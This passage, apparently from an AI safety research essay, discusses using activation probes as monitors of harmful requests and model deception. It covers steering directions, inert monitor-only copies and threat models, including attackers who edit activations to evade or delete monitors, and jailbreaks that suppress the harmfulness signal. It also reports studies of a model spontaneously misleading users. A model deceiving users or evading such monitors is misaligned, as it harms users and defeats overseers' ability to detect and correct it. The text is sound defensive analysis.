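The closest test involving deception is in Luikham's *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), which gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios with an incentive to mislead a user but no instruction to do so. Probes on the answer tokens detected this spontaneous deception with an AUROC of 0.98, but probes on the last token of the prompt, before the answer began, had an AUROC of only 0.60.

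Yet steering worked best with directions calculated from that last prompt token. Luikham took the scenarios where the model had fabricated something and steered the model away from deception. A direction from spontaneous deception made 86% of the answers honest, compared with 97% for a direction from instructed deception and an average of 35% for random directions. There were few scenarios, and a language model judged the answers.

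This supports the reply to the objection, because how well a direction detected deception did not match how well it controlled it. The result is less reassuring about security, because a direction from a token position with almost no readable signal still steered the model strongly. Making deception harder to read there would not have protected the model from steering. A direction can also work far from where someone found it, since Luikham applied each one to every token across 14 layers.

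### Harmfulness and refusal

A monitor of harmful requests might avoid using the refusal direction. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting tokens that the chat system adds. Harmful requests that the model accepted resembled other harmful requests at the first point, but resembled other accepted requests at the second. The harmfulness signal was therefore present even when the model didn't refuse.

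To check that the two directions did different things, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Steering towards harmfulness changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal generally left it at "No". In the comments on their LessWrong post about the paper, the researchers said the refusal direction seems to make the model produce refusal words. It could therefore push the answer towards "No" even if the model's judgement had changed, which makes the second result ambiguous but doesn't affect the first.

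The harmfulness signal also worked as a monitor. On persuasive jailbreaks of Qwen2, a detector based on it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful requests barely changed the signal. But the signal also affects the models' behaviour, because steering towards harmfulness made them refuse harmless requests.

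### Can a copy inform the monitor and drive nothing?

A monitor-only copy would have to pass three tests. A probe must be able to read it, and neither removing it nor pushing along it can change the model's behaviour. A copy could pass the removal test but fail the pushing test, because a model may respond to a hard push along a direction it doesn't normally use. *A necessity check for linear safety probes*, a LessWrong post, reports experiments on refusal and sycophancy in which every tested direction could steer the model, but removing the direction often didn't stop the behaviour.

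The results in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) suggest that a developer might place an inert copy where a probe can read it but the model's final output step can't. Billa applied each model's output step to its intermediate activations and measured how often this gave the right word. Across 24 pairs of answer categories in five models, concepts that were readable in this way were much easier to steer, with rank correlations of 0.86–0.91. In the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a small neural network could recover the answers to five kinds of question, but the output step couldn't, and steering there had no effect.

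That rule isn't enough by itself. *Steerable but Not Decodable* studied vectors that make a model perform a task, such as translation, without giving it examples. These vectors often steered the model even when the output step could not decode the answer at any intermediate layer. A failed attempt to steer is also weak evidence that a concept can't be steered. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) found that hundreds of concepts that had seemed impossible to steer could be steered after small changes to the tokens and layers used to find the direction.

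A developer could instead train for inertness directly. Let $k$ be the copy's direction and $f(h)$ the model's next-token predictions given activation $h$. The training loss could include

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inert}} = \mathbb{E}_{h,\alpha}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(h + \alpha k)\big)\right]$$

with pushes $\alpha$ of many sizes in both directions. Activation watermarking already limits changes to the model's predictions while it adds a signal along a secret key, but its loss has no term for someone pushing along that key. Nobody seems to have tested one.

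Pushing any copy hard enough would affect the model, because LayerNorm rescales the whole activation. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the activation makes the total $\sqrt{2}$ times longer, so LayerNorm shrinks everything else to 71% of its normal size. A vector a tenth as long shrinks the rest by only 0.5%. An attacker could still damage the model with a very large push, but that is much less useful than precise control over its refusals.

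### Would training keep a signal that the model doesn't use?

Ordinary training does nothing to preserve an inert copy, but it may not erase one quickly either. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step shrinks a weight by a millionth of its value, which adds up to about 10% over 100,000 steps.

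Interference is probably a bigger danger. Other updates can write unrelated information along the copy's direction, and this won't hurt the model's performance. In the earlier toy model with four copies, doubling the noise would cut recall from 95% to 37%, even with the signal intact and the threshold reset.

The copy might also stop being inert. Later safety training could teach the model to rely on it, because a clean indicator of harmfulness would help the model decide when to refuse. *A necessity check for linear safety probes* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training. A developer would therefore have to keep training the copy in every later run and repeat all three tests afterwards.

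*HARC* (2026) instead trains a model to couple its harmfulness and refusal directions. If refusal depends on the combined signal, safety training will tend to preserve it, but someone who can edit activations can use it to affect both directions. An inert copy gives an attacker little control over the model, but the attacker can delete it without making the model less capable.

### Who can push on the activations?

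The objection is strongest for open-weight models, as Teo and colleagues recognise by considering only threats to models whose internals people can edit. Someone running their own copy can steer it freely and leave out the monitor. The monitoring signal then offers no protection, so even a small increase in steerability adds risk without any benefit. The increase may well be small, however, because ordinary models are already easy to steer. In Teo and colleagues' tests, the original Llama 2 refused only 3% of harmful requests under steering, so extra copies of the signal could not lower that rate much further.

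The objection is weak for a model that people can reach only through a company's servers. Users can send text but can't add vectors to activations, and the company controls whether the monitor runs. An insider or someone who steals the weights could still steer the model, as could customers if the company sold steering as a feature. Prompts can also change activations indirectly. According to *HARC*, jailbreaks suppress both the harmfulness and refusal directions before the model starts its answer. But this is ordinary monitor evasion, and a weaker signal would make it easier.

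The developer can also use the signal to steer the model. If a probe detects that a model is about to deceive someone, the developer could respond by steering it towards honesty, and Luikham's results suggest that this can sometimes work. A company that releases some models openly and hosts others could train extra monitoring copies only into the hosted ones. It would then get any benefit from the copies without publishing weights that contain them.
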